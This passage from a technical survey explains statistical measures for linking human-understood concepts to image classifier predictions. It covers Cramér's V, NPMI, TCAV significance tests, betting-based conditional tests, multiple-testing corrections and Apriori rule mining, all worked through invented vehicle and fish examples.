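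But many combinations add nothing. On the same task, "stripe" and "window AND stripe" both had a V of 0.50. In a version of the classifier fine-tuned on the two vehicle classes, "light" scored 0.61 and "light AND cross" only 0.39. An AND column is worth reporting when its V is clearly higher than that of its parts, or when it reverses their direction.

SECA builds pairs only from concepts that passed the first test, so it can miss a pair that separates the classes when neither concept does so alone. In one experiment with stamped text, the female photos carried either a date alone or a date, a time and a city name. The male photos carried either a date and a time or a date and a city name. If the variants were equally common, half the photos of each gender would show a city and half would show a time, so neither concept would pass on its own and SECA would never build the pair. SECA did find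 the pairs in this experiment, with "NOT city AND NOT minute" at the top with a V of 0.50, presumably because the variants or the saliency maps were not perfectly even. It may miss such a combination in a real classifier.

### Why V has no direction

A concept and its negation always have the same V. Swapping ones and zeros exchanges the two rows of the count table and swaps the expected counts in the same way, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. "NOT stripe" therefore also scores 0.50, although it goes with vans.

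In the simplest experiment with stamped text, "hour" and "NOT hour" both had a V of 0.93. According to the description of the set-up, the times were stamped on the male photos, but the results section links "hour" to the female class. One of these must be a mistake, and the V values cannot show which.

With three or more classes, V is even less specific. A concept found in every shark image and no other gets a V of 1. So does a concept found in every lobster and tench image but in no shark image.

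Anyone who reports V should therefore also report how often the concept occurs in each class. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, write this conditional frequency as

p(c | y) = N_{y,c} / N_y,

the number of images in class y that contain concept c, divided by the number of images in the class. For stripes it is 0.75 for ambulances and 0.25 for vans, so the direction is obvious. SECA reports these frequencies too, and they also reveal concepts that several classes share, such as wheels. On its own, however, a frequency can mislead. Blue sky occurs in 45% of the images predicted A, which sounds like a lot until one sees the 55% for vans.

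Another option is a score with a sign. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) separates global scores, which summarise a whole table, from local ones, which describe one pair of values. Normalised pointwise mutual information is a local score, which *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022) defines as

NPMI(c, y) = −ln[ P(c, y) / (P(c) P(y)) ] / ln P(c, y).

The score runs from −1 (the two never occur together) through 0 (no association) to 1 (they always occur together). It is 0.41 for "stripe" and "ambulance", and −0.33 for "NOT stripe" and "ambulance". *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) applied scores of this kind to a classifier's predicted labels and found NPMI particularly useful when there are very many labels. With that many labels, a global score would reveal little about any one of them.

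### Mutual information

Dadvar and colleagues use a different global score to choose the ten concepts that POEM keeps. Mutual information measures how much knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the predicted class:

I(C; Y) = Σ_{c,y} P(c, y) log₂[ P(c, y) / (P(c) P(y)) ].

With two equally common classes, there is one bit of uncertainty about the class. Stripes remove 0.189 bits, lights 0.199, the two together 0.396 and blue sky 0.007. V gives the same ranking, because for weak associations mutual information is approximately V²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72V². Even for stripes, this approximation gives 0.180, close to the actual 0.189. With yes-or-no columns and two classes, choosing between the two scores therefore makes little practical difference, and neither score has a direction.

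### Rare concepts and unequal classes

With two classes, V can also be written in terms of the conditional frequencies:

V = |p(c | A) − p(c | V)| × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ),

where p is the share of images predicted A and q is the share of images with the concept. The first factor is the difference between the classes. The second depends only on how common the concept and the classes are, and it explains some results that look odd at first.

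Suppose a blue star appears in only 10 of the 200 images, all of them predicted A. The star is a perfectly reliable sign of the prediction "ambulance" in this set, yet its Cramér's V is only 0.23. A common concept that occurs in 62 of the images predicted A and 38 of those predicted V scores slightly higher, at 0.24. When the classes are equally large, a concept that occurs in a share q of the images can reach a Cramér's V of at most √(q/(1 − q)), and it does so when it occurs in only one class. The star's mutual information is also low, at 0.052 bits, and its NPMI with "ambulance" is 0.23.

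Because of this limit, a concept that occurs in seven or fewer of 200 images with equal classes cannot reach SECA's cut-off of 0.2. In a real case, the coats next to the stamped text were marked in 13% of the female images and 2% of the others, which gave a V of 0.19. If the classes were equally large, about 87% of the images with a marked coat were female, and no concept that rare could have scored above 0.28. Discarding the coats was right, but the same cut-off would also have discarded a rare concept that the classifier did use.

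The V of 0.50 for "NOT city AND NOT minute" is also strong given this ceiling. If the combination covered half of one class and none of the other, its V could not exceed 0.58. The ceiling also lowers the values of fine-grained labels, because splitting a concept into parts makes each part rarer. On the fish task, the separate shark concepts had values of about 0.65 or lower, below the 0.74 of the background concepts. When Balayn and colleagues joined the shark concepts with OR, the combined concept reached 0.83. A ranking that puts the background first may therefore only mean that the annotators divided the animal more finely than the water.

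Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. Suppose the classifier predicts "ambulance" for only 20 of the 200 images, and stripes still occur in 75% of those images and 25% of the others. Cramér's V drops from 0.50 to 0.33, mutual information from 0.189 to 0.070 bits, and NPMI from 0.41 to 0.35. The conditional frequencies stay the same, but the ambulance figure is less precise because one image now changes it by five percentage points. Values of V from tables with different class sizes are therefore hard to compare. Balayn and colleagues avoided most of the problem by balancing their datasets.

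### Scores that describe the dataset

V, mutual information, NPMI and conditional frequency measure how strongly a concept is associated with the classifier's prediction, but if the last column holds true labels, they describe the dataset instead. Chorna and colleagues deliberately use conditional frequency with true labels to find dataset biases, such as snow in photos of huskies. They use CLIP to identify the concepts in each photo.

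They then compare each frequency with a measurement from inside the network. For each layer and concept, they train a linear probe and average its probabilities over the images of a class. If the frequency in the dataset is high and the layer's average is low, they conclude that the network did not learn the bias. Like a projection onto a concept vector, the average shows what a layer represents, but not whether later layers use it.

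Choi and Lim go further and try to separate what defines a class from what merely accompanies it. About 75% of the photos labelled "leatherback sea turtle" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, show a beach, while only 15% were taken underwater. The shell belongs to the animal and the beach does not, although both are common. ConceptScope distinguishes them by covering parts of the image. Let m_c(x) be a mask that marks concept c in image x, and let P(y | x) be CLIP's similarity between the image and the name of class y. The two components of the score are

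necessity N(c, y) = average of P(y | x) / P(y | x without c),
sufficiency S(c, y) = average of P(y | only c) / P(y | x),

where the averages run over the images of the class and the mask determines what is removed or kept. The alignment score is A = (N + S)/2.

Suppose a turtle photo has a similarity score of 0.28 as a whole, 0.21 without the shell and 0.25 with only the shell (the numbers are invented). Then the shell has N = 1.33, S = 0.89 and A = 1.11. If the photo scores 0.27 without the beach and 0.18 with only the beach, the beach has N = 1.04, S = 0.64 and A = 0.84. ConceptScope calls a concept a target if its score is a chosen number of standard deviations above the class average, and context otherwise.

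For context concepts, Choi and Lim then calculate concept strength, the average activation over all the images of the class. They count a concept as a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the average for the class's context concepts. An activation of 1 in each of ten images raises a concept's strength as much as an activation of 0.1 in each of a hundred, so a rare but conspicuous object may score the same as a common, faint one. Concept strength is insensitive to class balance because it is calculated without the other classes, but for the same reason a background common to every class can count as a bias in each of them, even though its V would be near zero.

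The score nevertheless works well on datasets with known biases. In NICO++, where the training images tie each class to a particular background or other attribute, 73% to 74% of the test images that ConceptScope retrieved for a bias contained it, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. Choi and Lim also sorted ImageNet test photos by whether their target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average. Across 34 classifiers, accuracy was generally highest when both were strong and lowest when both were weak. A description of the dataset can therefore help predict where classifiers fail, although photos where both are weak may simply be harder to classify.

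The alignment score measures how CLIP responds to a changed image. To explain a particular classifier, one would have to replace P(y | x) with that classifier's own probability.

### Scores that measure effect on the output

Some methods do change a concept and observe how the classifier responds. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats a concept's importance φ_i as the sensitivity of the output to a change in that concept's activation. In its example, a photo of a St Bernard on a lawn, the concept "grass" may be necessary to describe the network's activations but have little effect on the prediction "St Bernard".

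Importance is defined for a single image, so the paper summarises it for a class with two numbers. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one in an image of the class. Reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images. Suppose the light is the most important concept in 60 of 100 ambulance photos, and the classifier gets 57 of those right. The light's prevalence, as a share, is 0.60 and its reliability is 0.95. If blue sky is the most important concept in 10 photos and the classifier gets 4 right, its prevalence is 0.10 and its reliability is 0.40, which suggests that the classifier relies on the sky when better evidence is missing.

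Prevalence is zero for a concept that always ranks second, however much it contributes. For a rare concept, reliability depends on only a few images, and in the sky example each photo changes it by 0.10. Both measures are calculated within one class, so unequal class sizes matter less, but they miss any van photos that the classifier labelled "ambulance" because of a light.

Importance is easiest to calculate when the class score is a weighted sum of concept values. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, study models of this kind, in which the score for class k is

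s_k = Σ_j θ_jk u_j + b_k,

where u_j is the value of concept j in the image and θ_jk is its weight for the class. The weight serves as the concept's importance for the whole class, and the product θ_jk u_j is its contribution in one image. A stripe with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the ambulance score, while a light with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 3 adds 1.5. Ranking the concepts by activation would put them in the wrong order. However, these models replace the original classifier's head with a newly trained layer, so the weights explain the new model and apply to the original only as far as the two agree.

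A concept can strongly affect a class score without being typical of that class. If wheels add 2 to the scores for both ambulance and van, the softmax probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. In a two-class table, wheels would then have high importance for each class but a V near zero. A concept can also have a high V without the classifier using it.

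## Statistical tests: which associations are more than chance

Every typicality score comes from a sample of images, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Blue sky has a V of 0.10 in the invented vehicle example, but a concept with no connection to the predictions could also reach that value by chance in 200 photos. A statistical test measures how easily this could happen. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that no association exists, and produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

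The meaning of a rejection depends on the null hypothesis and on what counts as one observation. In tests on concepts, an observation can be an image, an example picture or a training run, so two p-values of 0.01 can support different conclusions.

### The chi-square test

The null hypothesis of SECA's chi-square test is that a concept column and the predicted class are independent in the population from which the table's images are drawn. Each image is one observation. For a yes-or-no concept and two classes, if the null hypothesis is true, χ² exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples, so any larger value is significant at the 0.05 level. Stripes and lights, with values of 50 and 52.1, are well above this threshold. Blue sky has a χ² of 2 and a p-value of about 0.16, so its association with the predicted class is not significant.

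If the table had 2,000 images with the same proportions, blue sky would appear in 450 of the 1,000 images predicted A and 550 of the 1,000 predicted V. Then χ² would be 20 and the p-value would be below 0.001, but Cramér's V would still be 0.10. Rejecting the null hypothesis justifies concluding that some association exists in images like these, but not that it is strong or that the classifier uses the sky.

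Since V = √(χ²/N), the smallest significant V is √(3.84/N), which is 0.14 for 200 images, 0.11 for 300 and 0.04 for 2,000. The non-significant result for blue sky in the small table is therefore weak evidence that the sky is irrelevant, because 200 images are too few to distinguish a V of 0.10 from zero.

The test also assumes that the images are independent. If the 2,000 images were ten nearly identical video frames of each of 200 vehicles, χ² would still be 20, although the table would contain little more information than the original 200 photos.

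The chi-square p-value is an approximation, and it becomes less accurate when expected counts fall below about five, as they can for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in only eight of 200 images, and the classifier predicts A for all eight, the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.004. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible tables directly, gives 0.007.

### The TCAV test and the number of runs

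Kim and colleagues designed the test in TCAV to deal with meaningless concept vectors. A linear probe produces a vector for any set of example pictures, even a random assortment. They therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures as the counterexamples each time. Each run gives one TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which moving towards the concept raises the class's raw score. A two-sided t-test then compares the average of these scores with 0.5:

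t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. The null hypothesis is that the average score is 0.5, and one observation is a training run. Rejecting it shows that the average differs from 0.5 for these concept pictures, these class images and this layer of the network. Someone else's stripe photos might give a different answer.

The user chooses the number of runs, and that choice strongly affects the p-value. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15:

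| Runs | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 2.98 | 0.003 |

The network and the concept are the same in every row. A TCAV score of 0.52 means the concept raises the class score for 52% of the images, which explains very little about the class, yet 500 runs make it highly significant. The chi-square test has the same weakness, but enlarging its sample requires annotating more images, whereas extra TCAV runs take only computing time. It therefore makes sense to fix the number of runs in advance and report the mean and standard deviation along with the p-value.

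The test may also fail to filter out meaningless concepts, which is its purpose. If someone uses 50 random photos as the concept, those photos stay the same in every run, so the 500 vectors all point roughly from the average photo towards the average of those 50. This direction is arbitrary but consistent, and its score need not be 0.5. If the score is around 0.6, the t-test will probably reject the null hypothesis.

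A comparison with many random concepts, each with its own random pictures, deals with this better. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) describes TCAV's significance this way. The null hypothesis is that the concept's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of random concepts. If random concepts commonly score between 0.3 and 0.7, a score of 0.6 is unremarkable, no matter how many times one repeats the training.

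### How stable TCAV scores are

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that larger batches of random pictures make the concept vector more stable, but not necessarily the TCAV score. The vector's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N random pictures. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, and for some images the derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign.

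In their experiments on images, tabular data and text, the variance of the score levelled off either immediately or after a short decline. The curves they fitted for the image network ResNet50 imply that increasing the number of random pictures from 30 to 300 reduces the standard deviation of the score from about 0.05 to 0.04 at one layer and from about 0.06 to 0.03 at another. If the variance fell as 1/N, the standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about three. The explanation in terms of borderline images is only an intuition. Images that are merely near the boundary should settle eventually, but this may require more random pictures than anyone uses in practice.

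Averaging the score over s runs works better, because the variance of the average falls roughly as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with modest batches for a stable TCAV score, and larger batches for anyone who needs the vector itself. This is good advice for estimating the score, but the reduced variance also makes a mean of 0.52 statistically significant.

More runs also can't correct for a poor choice of non-concept images. *Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) uses an adversarial attack to show that the vector can depend strongly on the distribution of these images, which is largely arbitrary. If they all come from the same unsuitable collection, every run has the same bias and the t-test cannot detect it.

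The type of linear classifier matters too. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual support vector machine with a simpler vector, the difference between the average representations of pictures with and without the concept, using 30 runs per concept. For a network that detects melanoma, the support vector machine gave an average standard deviation of 0.25 for the scores and an average p-value of 0.115, while the simpler vector gave 0.12 and 0.025. Whether a concept counts as significant can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to the network being examined.

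Aslam and colleagues treat lower variance as an advantage of the simpler vector, which had the lower variance and p-values in most of their comparisons. On one network trained on synthetic shapes, however, its average p-value was 0.051, compared with 0.031 for the support vector machine. Low variance alone also does not show that a vector represents the intended concept, because a method can be consistently wrong.

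They also prove that the score loses most of its meaning at some layers. In many convolutional networks, everything after the final average-pooling layer is a fixed weighted sum plus a constant. The derivative of the raw score for class k is then w_k · v, where w_k contains the class's weights and v is the concept vector. This value is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1, and a random direction has about an even chance of scoring 1. Thirty runs that all give 1.000 therefore show only that w_k · v was positive each time, which is much weaker evidence than it may look.

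### Rank tests and permutation tests

A rank test can check whether a neuron or filter responds to the concept it is named after. Dalal and colleagues use such tests in concept induction, which proposes names for individual neurons. The null hypothesis is that the neuron's activations have the same distribution in images with and without the concept. Each image is one observation.

The Mann-Whitney test compares two groups using only the order of their values. Suppose the activations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in four images with a stripe, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 in four images without one. There are 16 ways to pair a striped image with an unstriped one, and the striped image has the higher activation in 14 of them. If stripes were irrelevant, all 70 possible arrangements of the ranks would be equally likely. A split at least this uneven in either direction occurs in 8 of them, so the p-value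 is 8/70, or about 0.11. Replacing 0.9 with 90 would not change this result, because the order would stay the same. The share of pairs, 14/16 or 0.875, also measures the strength of the association, and it does not automatically grow with the sample size.

Rejecting the null hypothesis here supports the neuron's name, but the neuron may also respond to other things, as with the filter that may have responded to both cups and toilets. The calculation does not use the predicted class. The test also needs images that were not used to choose the name. If someone named the neuron "stripe" after looking at the images that activate it most, those images will fit the name whether or not it is a good one.

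Permutation tests do not need a formula for the distribution under the null hypothesis, so they suit the curved concept regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar. The null hypothesis is that the labels "concept" and "no concept" are unrelated to the network's representations of the example pictures. One trains the region's classifier and measures its accuracy on held-out pictures, then shuffles the labels and repeats both steps, say 999 times. If four of the classifiers trained on shuffled labels are at least as accurate as the original, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Each observation in this test is one example picture, and rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the network's representations contain information about the concept.

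### Testing a concept given the others

A concept may be associated with a prediction only because it often occurs with another concept. For two yes-or-no concepts, one can check this by splitting the images by one concept and testing the other within each group. Among 100 vehicle images with a stripe, all 60 that also have a light are classified as "ambulance", compared with 15 of the 40 without a light (χ² = 50). Among the 100 images without a stripe, 25% are classified as "ambulance" whether or not they have a light, so χ² is zero. The light therefore adds information beyond the stripe, but only in images that have a stripe.

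Dividing the table becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. With 20 concepts, the 19 not being tested can occur in 524,288 combinations, most of which would not appear in any image in the table. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, developed tests for about this many concepts. The tests use the classifier's score for one class and measure each concept by projecting the image's representation onto a concept vector.

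Their marginal null hypothesis, like that of the chi-square test, is that the score is independent of the concept. The conditional null hypothesis is that the concept adds no information about the score beyond what all the other concepts on the list provide. In their example, the concept "stick" may be associated with the class "dog" but add no information beyond "tail" and "paws". Both tests use images as observations. A local version tests whether a concept matters in one image, using simulated representations that share that image's values for chosen concepts.

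Teneggi and Sulam test these hypotheses by betting. In the conditional test, they take one image at a time and draw a replacement for the concept's value from the distribution one would expect given the other concepts in that image. If the concept adds no information about the score, the real value and the replacement are interchangeable, and nobody can profit on average from betting on the difference. The bettor starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and after each image

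K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t),

where v_t is the stake as a fraction of current wealth and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The payoff is positive when the real value fits the pattern seen in earlier images better than the replacement does. Both v_t and κ_t can be negative, because one can bet in either direction.

The test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. With a constant stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4, each bet multiplies wealth by 1.2, so wealth passes 20 at the 17th bet. If the null hypothesis is true and the replacements come from the correct distribution, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. The analyst can therefore check the result after every image and stop as soon as wealth reaches 20. Adding TCAV runs until a t-test's p-value falls below 0.05, however, would produce false findings far more than 5% of the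 time.

The number of images the test needs to reject the null hypothesis, or rejection time, also ranks the concepts, because stronger associations tend to need fewer images. Teneggi and Sulam prefer this to ranking by p-value, since p-values do not measure the size of an effect. Their synthetic experiments support this tendency, but the rejection times have no statistical guarantees. Concepts with similar times could easily swap ranks if the images came in a different order.

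The guarantee against false findings also depends on the true distribution of one concept given the others, which is unknown for real images. Teneggi and Sulam estimate it from data, and a poor estimate can make an irrelevant concept look important. The test can also miss real effects. In one of their simulations, a test with a linear kernel never detected the dependence, no matter how strong it was. A failure to reject may therefore be due to the choice of kernel.

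Redundant concepts create another difficulty. In the experiment with stamped text, "hour" and "minute" both had a V of 0.93, and each adds almost nothing once the other is known. A conditional test could therefore find neither significant, even though the time stamp was the main clue. Running the marginal test as well, and testing near-duplicates as a group, helps avoid this mistake.

Even a conditional rejection accounts only for the concepts on the list. If ambulances with a light also tend to have a red cross and the list omits the cross, the test may attribute the cross's effect to the light. Teneggi and Sulam also prove that a concept can be statistically related to a linear classifier's output even when the concept's vector is at right angles to the classifier's weights. Moving the representation along that vector would not change the output, so their tests and TCAV can disagree without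 either being wrong.

### Many tests at once

A threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of a false finding in a single test. The pedestrian table of Balayn and colleagues had 78 visual elements. If none of them were related to the predictions, testing each at 0.05 would give about 4 significant results on average (78 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 98%. Testing all 3,003 pairs of elements would add about 150 more significant results.

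The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 78 concepts, this gives 0.05/78 ≈ 0.00064, which keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. The correction is simple and works regardless of how the tests depend on one another, but it makes weak real associations hard to find.

False-discovery-rate methods tolerate some false findings as long as their share stays small. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Janik and Sankaran propose for concept discovery, sorts the p-values of J tests and compares the j-th smallest with jα/J. It then rejects every hypothesis up to the last one that meets its threshold. For five invented concepts and α = 0.05:

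| Concept | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Stripe | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Cross | 0.021 | 0.03 |
| Road | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Sky | 0.600 | 0.05 |

The procedure keeps the light, the stripe and the cross. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.01 for each of the five tests, would keep only the light, while uncorrected tests would keep all three and the road. The guarantee applies to the average over many analyses, so more than 5% of the findings in a single analysis may be false. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a suitable way, which is doubtful for a table that contains both "stripe" and "NOT stripe".

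Teneggi and Sulam use a version for bets that does not need this assumption. With m concepts, the kth rejection requires a wealth of m/(kα). For 20 concepts at α = 0.05, the first three thresholds are 400, 200 and about 133.

Janik and Sankaran screened directions in the network's representation without naming any concepts first, much as geneticists screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease. Running a separate randomisation test for every direction would take a lot of computation, so they used the bulk of the candidates to estimate what uninteresting directions look like, then picked out the ones that differed. They also replaced the TCAV score with the standard deviation of the derivatives, because many directions had a positive derivative for every image in the class and so received the same score.

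They tried this on a small network trained on 2,000 simulated points in a plane. Of 500 random directions, the ones the method selected broadly matched the boundaries between the classes. This is encouraging, but the example is very simple. The method assumes that most candidates are uninteresting, which is plausible for random directions but much less so for a table of concepts that annotators found in highlighted areas. The standard deviation would also miss a direction that raises the class's probability by the same amount in every image, because its value would be zero.

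Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction in TCAV, but only for two hypotheses. Testing 20 concepts for three classes at five layers takes 300 tests and would require a threshold of about 0.00017. Even then, a small effect can pass the threshold if the number of runs is unlimited. With 1,000 runs, the average score of 0.52 from the earlier example would have a p-value of about 0.00003.

### Testing pairs that the same data selected

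Another problem is that SECA uses the same images to select concepts and to test their combinations. Suppose two concepts are unrelated to the predictions, but by chance each occurs in 57 of 100 images predicted A and 43 of 100 predicted V. Each then has a χ² of 3.92 and a p-value of 0.048, so both narrowly pass. If the two occur independently within each class, their AND column contains about 32 images predicted A and 18 predicted V. Its p-value is about 0.02, which looks like stronger evidence than either concept provides alone, but it results from the same two chance differences.

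A NOT column always has the same p-value as the original column, so it passes the test whenever the original does. Four false findings among the single concepts can therefore produce four NOT columns and up to six AND columns, bringing the total to 14 entries. Because the data determined which pairs SECA built, a valid correction has to count every pair it could have built.

Balayn and colleagues describe no correction for multiple testing. They also expect the significance test to keep annotation errors out of the results, which is optimistic because one in 20 unrelated columns passes the test by chance.

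Their published tables are safer than this suggests, because they report only concepts with a V of at least 0.2. With 300 images and two classes, that V corresponds to a χ² of 12 and a p-value of about 0.0005, slightly stricter than Bonferroni for 78 concepts. For all 3,003 pairs, Bonferroni would require a V of about 0.25, so pairs just above the cut-off are somewhat suspect. On the fish task, which has three classes, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a weaker p-value of 0.0025. The cut-off also gives this protection only because the sample is large enough. With 100 images and two classes, it would correspond to a p-value of 0.046 and would barely correct for multiple tests.

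One remedy is to select concepts on half the images and test the combinations on the other half. The p-values from the second half are then valid, although they still need to be corrected for the number of combinations tested. Splitting the images also makes the tests less sensitive. With 150 images instead of 300, the smallest significant V rises from 0.11 to 0.16, even before any correction.

Another remedy keeps all the images but repeats the whole analysis on shuffled data. Each repetition shuffles the column of predictions, reruns the selection and the construction of NOT and AND columns, and records the highest V overall. After 999 shuffles, a combination from the real data counts as significant at 0.05 only if fewer than 50 of these maximum values reach its V. This accounts for the selection and preserves the correlations between concepts. It takes little computing time for a table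 of 300 rows, so there is not much reason to skip it.

None of these methods is designed to remove associations like the one between the predicted gender and the coats next to the stamped text. With 300 images, the coats' V of 0.19 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. The coats really were associated with the predictions in that table, and annotating more images would only have made the p-value smaller.

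## Association rules and other learned rules over concepts

SECA's statistical tests cover combinations of at most two concepts. Rule learners search for longer combinations and write each as a rule such as "if stripe and light, then ambulance", with concepts before the "then" and a predicted class after it. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) includes association rule mining among the ways to describe a model using only a list of its inputs and outputs. A rule therefore shows only that the concepts and the prediction occur together in the data, not that the concepts caused the prediction.

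### Support, confidence and lift

Three numbers describe a rule "if C, then y". Let n(C) be the number of images with all the concepts in C, n(y) the number with predicted class y, n(C, y) the number with both, and N the number of images in the table. Then

support = n(C, y) / N,
confidence = n(C, y) / n(C),
lift = confidence / (n(y) / N).

In the invented vehicle example, 100 of the 200 images contain a stripe, and the classifier predicts "ambulance" for 75 of those. The rule "if stripe, then ambulance" has a support of 75/200 = 0.375, a confidence of 75/100 = 0.75 and a lift of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The lift means that the classifier predicts "ambulance" one and a half times as often for images with a stripe as for images in general, whereas a lift of 1 would mean no association.

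Dadvar and colleagues calculate support from every image that matches the concepts, whatever its prediction, which would give the stripe rule a support of 0.5. The calculations below include only images that match both sides of the rule.

Lift is the ratio inside the logarithm of NPMI, so unlike Cramér's V it distinguishes positive from negative associations. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so lift for class y cannot exceed N/n(y), which is 2 for two equally common classes, 3 for three, and 10 for a class that receives a tenth of the predictions. A lift of 1.8 is close to the maximum in a balanced two-class table but far below it for a rare class. With two balanced classes, lift is twice the confidence, so both rank the rules in the same order.

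### Running Apriori on the vehicle images

Balayn and colleagues use Apriori, a standard algorithm for mining frequent combinations, to find SECA's rules. Apriori relies on the fact that a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. If too few images have both a stripe and the prediction "van", then too few can have a stripe, a blue sky and that prediction, so Apriori skips counting them.

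Suppose the minimum support is 0.25, or 50 images. Apriori first counts single items, including the classes. Stripe, blue sky, A and V each occur in 100 images and light occurs in 80, so all five pass. It then counts the pairs:

| Pair | Images | Support | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, light | 60 | 0.30 | yes |
| Stripe, A | 75 | 0.375 | yes |
| Light, A | 65 | 0.325 | yes |
| Blue sky, V | 55 | 0.275 | yes |
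| Blue sky, A | 45 | 0.225 | no |
| Stripe, V | 25 | 0.125 | no |
| Light, V | 15 | 0.075 | no |

No image has both predictions. The example also omits how often blue sky occurs with a stripe or a light, but those counts do not matter.

Apriori next builds a candidate set of three only if all its pairs have passed. The set {stripe, light, A} qualifies, and its 60 images give it a support of 0.30. Every other set of three that includes a class contains a discarded pair, so Apriori prunes it without counting its images. For example, {stripe, blue sky, A} contains {blue sky, A}, and {stripe, blue sky, V} contains {stripe, V}. No set of four that includes a class can pass, so the search for rules ends.

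The last step turns the surviving sets into rules. Balayn and colleagues allow only concepts before the "then" and only a predicted class after it, which leaves four:

| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe → A | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Light → A | 0.325 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| Stripe and light → A | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Blue sky → V | 0.275 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The blue sky rule passes even though the chi-square test found no significant association, because support only measures how common a combination is. A minimum confidence of, say, 0.7 would remove this rule.

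That would leave no rule for vans, because the absence of stripes and lights distinguishes the vans in this table. With an added "NOT stripe" column, Apriori would find the rule "if no stripe, then van", with a support of 0.375 and a confidence of 0.75. SECA runs Apriori before it adds any NOT columns, so its mined rules mention only concepts that are present. However, these rules can be longer than the pairs in its statistical tests. On the real vehicle task, one rule linked a white vehicle side, a black tire and an orange stripe to "ambulance".

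### Rare rules and the support threshold

Pruning saves a lot of counting because the 78 visual elements in the pedestrian table form 76,076 sets of three. But the support threshold also determines which rules the analyst sees. On the fish task, the rule with the highest lift combined a tench's head, body and fin. This combination was fairly rare, so the rule appeared only when Balayn and colleagues set the threshold below 0.2.

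The support threshold of 0.2 is strict because support is measured over all the images, not within each class. The fish images come from three equally large classes, so if the predictions are about equally balanced, a rule for tench can have a support of at most about 0.33. To reach 0.2, the head, body and fin would have to occur together in 60% of the images classified as tench. With ten equally common classes, no rule could reach 0.2. It makes more sense to set the threshold as a share of each class.

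Lowering the threshold lets in rules that arise by chance. Suppose that 1,000 sets of three concepts are unrelated to the predictions and each occur in exactly five images. If "ambulance" and "van" are the only classes and are predicted equally often, the probability that all five images are predicted as "ambulance" is 1/32. About 31 sets would therefore produce a rule for "ambulance", and about 31 would produce one for "van", each with the highest possible confidence (1) and lift (2).

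Lift can be as high for a rule based on few images as for one based on many. The blue star occurred in only 10 vehicle images, all predicted A. Its Cramér's V was just 0.23, but its lift is 2.0, the same as for "stripe and light", which is based on 60 images. Each rule should therefore be reported with the number of images it is based on. The shuffling test that suits SECA's combinations also works for lift when comparing rules with similar support.

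### Redundant rules

Apriori often returns several overlapping rules for the same finding. In the pedestrian photos where the men face forwards and the women face away, SECA's rules for the male class included "short", "black and short" and "black hair and short hair", all with a lift between 1.4 and 1.6. The rules for the female class included "long", "long hair" and "long hair and black hair", all with a lift between 1.6 and 1.8.

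SECA's overlapping columns make this worse. Any image with a 1 for "short black hair" also has a 1 for "hair", "short" and "black". Adding any of those three to a rule that already contains "short black hair" doesn't change which images the rule matches, so a single pattern can appear as eight rules with identical scores.

A simple remedy is to keep a longer rule only if its confidence is clearly higher than that of every shorter rule it contains. "Stripe and light" passes because its confidence is 1.00 and the better of its two parts reaches only 0.81. "If no stripe and no light, then van" fails because its confidence is 0.75, the same as for "no stripe" alone. This check compares rules only with their own parts, so it can't detect that two rules with different concepts cover mostly the same images.

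### Choosing rules as a group

POEM uses two methods that each choose a short list of rules as a set. One is the explanation table, which lists patterns of concepts and, for each pattern, the distribution of predictions among the images that match it. Dadvar and colleagues describe its goal as finding the patterns that best reconstruct the distribution of predictions over the images.

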